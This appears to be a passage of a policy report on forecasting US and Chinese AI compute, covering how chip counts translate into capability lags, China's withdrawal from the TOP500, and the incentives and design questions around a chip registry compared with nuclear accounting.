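| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined advantage | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The 200-fold gap for 2026 is based only on what Chinese HBM can support, which is around 120,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e that year. The rest comes from chips with slower memory, a stockpile of foreign HBM that should run out in 2026, and smuggling. Including it narrows the gap to about 26-fold. The 1% figure for 2028 is likewise a forecast of what China's HBM industry can support. Huawei may well produce more, because half of its chips in 2026 use the slower memory and it could keep making them.

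Epoch AI also tested how far smuggled memory could change the result. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about the expansion of China's memory industry, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

So the conclusion that Huawei stays far behind is much more secure than any single figure for its output. But that conclusion depends on measuring output in H100e, which overstates how well Nvidia's newest chips perform on work limited by memory speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

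Nor is Huawei's output the same as China's compute, which also includes imports, smuggled chips, other Chinese designs and rentals.

### From Rhodium's range to a capability lag

Rhodium Group, a research firm, tried to include those other sources in December 2026, when it compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two US policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, the US government lets Chinese firms rent American chips through US hyperscalers. In the enforcement scenario, it restricts such rentals, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

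| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The two policies can lead to the same ratio in 2030. A fivefold American advantage could arise if Washington made deals and Chinese factories did badly, or if Washington enforced its controls and Chinese factories did well. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

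The ratio's American figure is based on where chips are located and its Chinese figure on who can use them, so a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents could be counted in both.

Feeding these ratios into the lag formula, with effective compute growing tenfold a year as before, gives:

| Compute ratio | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months |
| 5 | 8 months |
| 7 | 10 months |
| 12 | 13 months |
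| 17 | 15 months |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, a nearly sixfold difference in compute becomes a difference of only nine months.

The growth rates in the formula are also uncertain. The range is 4 to 10 months if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, but 9 to 24 months if efficiency grows only 1.57-fold. Choosing between two published estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore affect the result more than US export policy and China's chip production combined.

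The formula has also overestimated lags. It predicted 10 months for a compute ratio of 7, but the observed lags were 2 to 7 months. If it overestimates by the same proportion in 2030, the range becomes roughly 1 to 10 months. That range includes every lag observed in 2026, so the forecast cannot show whether Chinese models will be closer to American ones in 2030 or further behind. None of these lags is precise enough to quote to the nearest month.

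Other forecasters have allowed for this in different ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, considered why an American advantage of five times the compute might leave China only three to six months behind, rather than the eight months the formula gives. Part of its explanation is that developers can learn a rival's methods by studying its published papers, querying its models and hiring its researchers.

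RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, although the United States had far more chips. They came close but fell short, judging by their average lag of four months on Epoch AI's index in early 2026. The prediction was still more accurate than the lag of 17 to 25 months that the largest training runs suggested for DeepSeek-R1. RAND expected the American advantage in compute to have its main effect in the wider economy.

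Export policy can quickly change the ratio of US to Chinese computing power when analysts count only new chips. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the United States would obtain less than 4 times as much. In the most permissive case, China would obtain slightly more than the United States.

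The actual ratio for 2026 seems to be between the first two cases. If world sales grew 2.5-fold from about 13 million H100e in 2025, and the United States received 72% of them, it obtained about 24 million. China obtained roughly 1.5 million from Huawei, smuggling and the few H200s that crossed the border. The ratio is then about 16, and including other Chinese chip designers would lower it somewhat.

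### Models that go from compute to capability

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass the training-compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. They first projected the total compute developers will use for training, then how developers will divide it between models of different sizes. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>.

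Those intervals span about a factor of three, which is narrow for a forecast of this kind. Chip records help only a little with this forecast. About 37,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, so the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported over 400 such runs at once. Demand for large models and developers' decisions about how to use their chips will therefore limit the number of runs well before hardware does.

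A threshold is also a poor stand-in for capability. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the leading models, although its training compute was probably far below the higher threshold.

Other researchers forecast what models will be able to do. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute. Developers use compute both to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so if compute growth slows, both sources of progress slow. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, the paper finds that some milestones could arrive years later than they would if the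 trend simply continued.

The evidence since then points the other way. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold a year, much faster than any of the main measures of hardware:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
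| METR's time horizon | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5-fold | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024–2025 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Their growth has therefore sped up, while growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. This makes a fixed link between the two growth rates hard to defend. It doesn't completely refute Whitfill and colleagues, because the leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's and METR has changed its tasks.

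Ho and colleagues found that ten times the training compute corresponds to tasks about four times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much hardware contributes. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training compute would lengthen time horizons by a factor of 2.6 a year, a little over 40% of the observed growth on a logarithmic scale. To explain the rest, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about ninefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's tenfold estimate and well above most others. The conversion comes from Llama models that predate reasoning models, so it may not apply to current agents.

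The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, published at the end of 2025, adds a feedback loop in which compute and research work improve the algorithms, better algorithms lengthen time horizons, and AI systems with longer time horizons do more of the research. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than that of the group's previous model, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before full automation.

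The group's compute forecast has needed less revision. In April 2025 it expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100e, which implies about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 20 million. Forecasters can therefore have to revise a capability date by years even when their forecast of the number of chips is nearly right.

### Surprises that hardware can and cannot limit

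Forecasters cannot predict a new algorithm from chip records. DeepSeek's lag more than halved in a month when it released R1, although its chips had not changed. Forecasters can use the records to estimate the limits on what a developer can do with a new method, because training a larger model and serving it to millions of people both take hardware.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If the agents used 1% of OpenAI's compute today, they would need all of it in less than seven months, unless the price of running them fell. Hardware will therefore slow this growth fairly soon, but hardware records can't show how much each agent contributes to speeding up research in the meantime.

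Chip counts cannot settle a dispute, described by Rhodium Group, over what would follow if AI systems could build their successors without human help. Some expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage, and others expect the effects to be gradual. If the leader did gain a decisive advantage, a six-month lag in 2030 could matter as much as a fifteen-month lag.

Policy changes are also hard to foresee. On 8 December 2025 the US government announced that it would approve H200 sales to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). An analyst who updated a forecast that day would have expected a large rise in Chinese compute, but Beijing then held up most of the imports. In November 2026 Washington tightened its policy with a rule on remote access. Anthropic treats policy on Chinese access to compute as one of the main differences between its two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American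 lead and one with China near the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

Records at least make it possible to estimate the size of such a change. If Beijing admitted all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the middle estimate of Chinese-owned compute at the end of 2025 would rise from 1.9 million to 2.5 million H100e. In the lag formula, that increase corresponds to about six weeks.

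A disruption to chip factories would have a larger effect on any forecast that depends on chips not yet made. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. After a war or blockade around Taiwan, a current ownership record would become more useful, because existing chips would be most of what anyone had for years.

Hardware also sets an approximate ceiling on training. The table assumes that a developer uses a whole site for 90 days at 35% of its 16-bit speed:

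| Site | H100e | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.1 million | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Pilz and colleagues' forecast, June 2030 | 20 million | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

A developer could exceed these figures by training for longer, using 8-bit numbers or connecting several sites. Together, these changes might raise them by a factor of five or ten. A run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP before 2028 would still be out of reach, regardless of algorithmic progress. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so existing sites could support a run six times as large without additional chips.

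## How governments and companies would react to being measured

Ownership records are likely to become less reliable once governments base decisions on them. An owner that could lose its supply of chips by being counted has good reason to avoid the count. Something similar has already happened with supercomputers, as Chinese centres largely stopped reporting their leading machines to the TOP500, the list that outsiders used to compare countries.

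### How China left the TOP500

The TOP500 has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators volunteer their own results on a test in which the computer solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. The November 2019 list included 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones, but the United States had 37.8% of the total performance and China had 31.9% (TOP500, 2019).

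By then China was already keeping machines off the list. South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* reported in June 2019, citing unnamed sources, that officials had withheld the newest Shuguang supercomputers to avoid worsening the trade dispute with Washington. Those machines could exceed 200 petaflop/s, while the top American machine had scored 149. The US Commerce Department still put five Chinese supercomputer developers on its trade blacklist within days of the list's release.

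Larger omissions followed. In 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that China had two machines capable of more than 1,000 petaflop/s (one exaflop/s). Japan's Fugaku led the list at the time with a score of 442 petaflop/s, so anyone relying on the list would have put Japan first.

Outsiders learned of these machines mainly from people who worked with them. A contact at a Chinese centre, unhappy that the engineers would get no recognition abroad, told The Next Platform about the test results. Researchers also entered work done on the machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Ling reported in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra visited Beijing in 2023 and afterwards thought three such machines might be running.

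This evidence established that the machines existed and roughly how fast they were, but left the details unclear. Dongarra said nobody had run the standard tests on them, but The Next Platform's sources said the tests had been run. Reports of the peak speed of one machine, Tianhe-3, range from 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s. China's own national ranking doesn't settle these questions because it also leaves out the exascale machines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*.

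The later counts in this table come from South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, Digitimes and Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026):

| TOP500 list | Chinese systems | Fastest Chinese system listed, petaflop/s | Fastest reported but unlisted, petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 93 | Over 200 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 93 | Over 1,000 |
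| November 2024 | 62 | 93 | Over 1,000 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 2,198 | About 1,300 |

The number of Chinese systems on the list fell by 87% while China was building much faster machines. As the speed needed to get onto the list more than doubled, old Chinese systems dropped off and few new ones replaced them. Digitimes described the 2024 figures as a sharp downturn in China's supercomputing capabilities, although the same article noted that China had submitted no new machines.

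Fear of sanctions seems to be the main reason Chinese centres withdrew from the TOP500. By mid-2022 the US government had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organisations, and a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely". Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, describes a talk by James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 to institutions on the blacklist. Lockwood writes that any Chinese centre that listed a machine was banned from buying American processors. That is probably too strong, given how many Chinese systems were on the TOP500, but the largest centres had good reason to expect a ban.

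In June 2026 China returned to first place with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that was new to the list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* suggests that disclosure had become less risky, because the design is entirely Chinese and the developers reportedly used no public money. Lockwood heard that the developers still had to fight officials for permission to submit it.

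LineShine provides 12% of the total performance in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). China's listed computing power therefore jumped largely because someone disclosed a machine that had been running since late 2025. The record is still incomplete, since TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November. The three machines would have a combined share of about 22% if the two from 2021 were added at their reported speeds.

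Even a complete TOP500 list would be a poor guide to AI. LineShine came fourth on a test that allows less precise arithmetic, with 7.92 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 8,000 H100s, a tenth of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that the big cloud companies mostly don't submit their AI clusters, and The Next Platform (2025) reports that a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois boycotts the list. A machine's absence therefore doesn't prove that its owner fears sanctions.

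### Understating, overstating and staying under a threshold

Owners may understate their holdings because they obtained chips illegally, want to avoid regulation, or don't want a rival to respond by buying more. Analysts could still measure growth correctly if the hidden share stayed constant, but it changes with the penalty for disclosure. If an owner's true holdings double while the reported share falls from 90% to 60%, the record shows growth of only 33%. Dongarra similarly told Chik in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that the machines missing from the Top500 list alter its historical information.

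Other owners and suppliers want to look bigger, to attract investors, customers or subsidies. In June 2023, 19 of the 44 new entries on the TOP500 came from one software company's site. Lenovo, the manufacturer, had divided the company's cluster and submitted the parts separately. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) calculates that the list would have had only 27 new entries if Lenovo had submitted the site as two clusters. Dividing the cluster made Lenovo the list's largest supplier and raised the number of American systems without adding any computing power.

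If a registry added up the speed of each owner's chips, an owner would find it harder to inflate its total by dividing a cluster. The owner could still declare chips that it has ordered but not received, or that it can't yet power.

Reporting thresholds create a different problem by discouraging some owners from adding chips. Suppose crossing a threshold costs an owner $3 million a year in audits and paperwork, and each additional chip earns $1,500 a year in profit. An owner just below the threshold would profit from crossing it only if it added more than 2,000 chips. Many owners would stop just below the threshold, and few would have holdings slightly above it. A regulator could look for that pattern, but it would show only that owners were responding to the threshold, not which of them were lying.

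Owners can also divide their chips between sites or companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres. A lower threshold makes it harder to avoid monitoring this way, but it also covers many more owners who pose little risk.

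Thresholds based on training compute have the same weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and US thresholds rely on figures from developers, with no independent technical check. A developer could stay below the limit by distilling another model or by spreading its training across providers that report separately.

### What chipmakers stand to gain

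Chip designers have the best records of first sales, but they profit from sales that a registry might prevent. Nvidia earns as much from a chip that later reaches a smuggler as from one that stays with its first buyer. It has legal and reputational reasons to look for diverted chips, but it can lose a customer by finding them.

Nvidia says it has now found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips, but it hasn't given a count. The statement may be correct, but only Nvidia, which supplied the chips, has detailed evidence. Chip designers that want looser export controls also benefit when officials believe that foreign rivals are catching up, so their statements about those rivals need checking too.

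Chip designers' sales totals are more trustworthy than their reports of where the chips went, because publishing false revenue figures is a crime and analysts can compare the figures with customers' spending and TSMC's production. It therefore makes sense to use designers' figures for the number of chips sold and have someone else verify the chips' locations. Under CSET's proposal, a certified third party would run these location checks, although it would probably still depend on designers for the secret keys inside the chips.

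### Would a shared registry reduce suspicion?

Supporters of openness argue that governments tend to assume the worst about what they can't see. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own. Estimates of China's AI chips could lead to a similar mistake. The high estimate of 2.8 million H100e is almost 50% above the middle one, and a cautious American planner might prepare for the high one.

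A registry would narrow that range only if owners declared smuggled chips, which is unlikely. Sastry and colleagues also accept that openness can intensify a race. For example, two countries that each believed they had a comfortable lead might both spend more after learning that they were level.

A registry could also support an agreement between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add random audits and, later, security features inside the chips. Only countries with approved regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips. This would reverse the incentive that damaged the TOP500, because reporting would help a country obtain chips instead of putting its supply at risk. The offer would appeal less to China as Huawei makes more chips.

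In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should know where advanced AI chips are, much as they try to track fissile material, so that hostile groups can't get the chips. A government can do this without publishing anything or sharing its records with a rival.

### Trade secrets, privacy and sabotage

Sastry and colleagues, who suggest a registry, warn that a regulator's records of companies' training compute would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies, and that staff who left the regulator for a competitor could take valuable information with them. A list of chips would reveal less, since it doesn't describe how anyone trained a model. But new purchases could still show a company's plans months before it launched a product.

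Publishing only national totals, after a delay, would avoid most of the harm that disclosure could do to companies. The largest companies also have less to lose than they might claim, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their holdings. Smaller companies, whose purchases outsiders can't estimate, have a stronger case for confidentiality.

On privacy, Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a registry and whether it could exempt small-scale users. Their best answer is to cover only certain chips, or only large quantities of them. They also point out that governments already track many transactions. American businesses, for instance, must report cash payments above $10,000, less than a third of the H100's price at release. Privacy is a much bigger concern if the authorities monitor the chips' work, because it may involve personal data.

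A registry of exact locations could also help saboteurs and thieves. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to threaten sabotage against rivals' most dangerous AI projects, including attacks on data centres. A registry would add little about the biggest sites, which satellites can already find, but it would reveal much more about smaller sites and backup facilities. Any public version should therefore leave out exact addresses.

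The hardest objection to answer is that a registry could create false confidence. An official total may look more authoritative than an outside estimate even when it leaves out more chips. The registry's keeper could publish an estimate of the missing chips beside every total, but this would require evidence from outside the registry, so independent estimates would still be necessary.

### Who should hold the data

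The TOP500 case is a reason not to give the whole record to an agency that also imposes sanctions. Chinese owners would have little reason to tell the US Commerce Department about their chips if it might then try to cut off the supply. But an agency without legal powers couldn't compel anyone to report, and an international body that held every country's data would attract spies from all of them.

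Sharing less of the data may work better than finding an ideal organization to hold it. Sastry and colleagues compare privacy-preserving checks on AI to "information barriers" in nuclear verification, which let inspectors confirm that a warhead has certain properties without learning more about it. For a chip registry, each state could deposit a sealed list and publish a digital fingerprint of it that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the state would open only those. This would keep most of the list secret, but it couldn't detect chips that the state had left off.

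### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors can draw fairly strong conclusions from declared material because physics determines roughly how much a weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. Enrichment also helps distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% and weapons typically use about 90%.

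Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, whereas a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods on the main nuclear export-control list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

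Factories could still under-report their output. To catch this, monitors could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials, according to Baker's (2023) study of what AI treaties could learn from nuclear verification, which Sastry and colleagues cite. Sastry and colleagues think secret production of advanced chips is unlikely in any case, because the chips are so difficult to make.

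A count of chips is harder to interpret than a count of plutonium. No fixed number of chips corresponds to a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep lowering the number needed. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 370 in three years. Someone in another country can also use a chip over a network, which is impossible with plutonium. From outside, a chip training a model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

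Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI is much harder to verify than nuclear weapons because its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Chip accounting can limit how much computing power a state hides, but it can't detect a better algorithm.

Chips could help by metering their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so they are unlikely to be ready before late 2031. Ansari argues that the meters, like IAEA safeguards, would only need to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin sooner by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, but only if states let them in.
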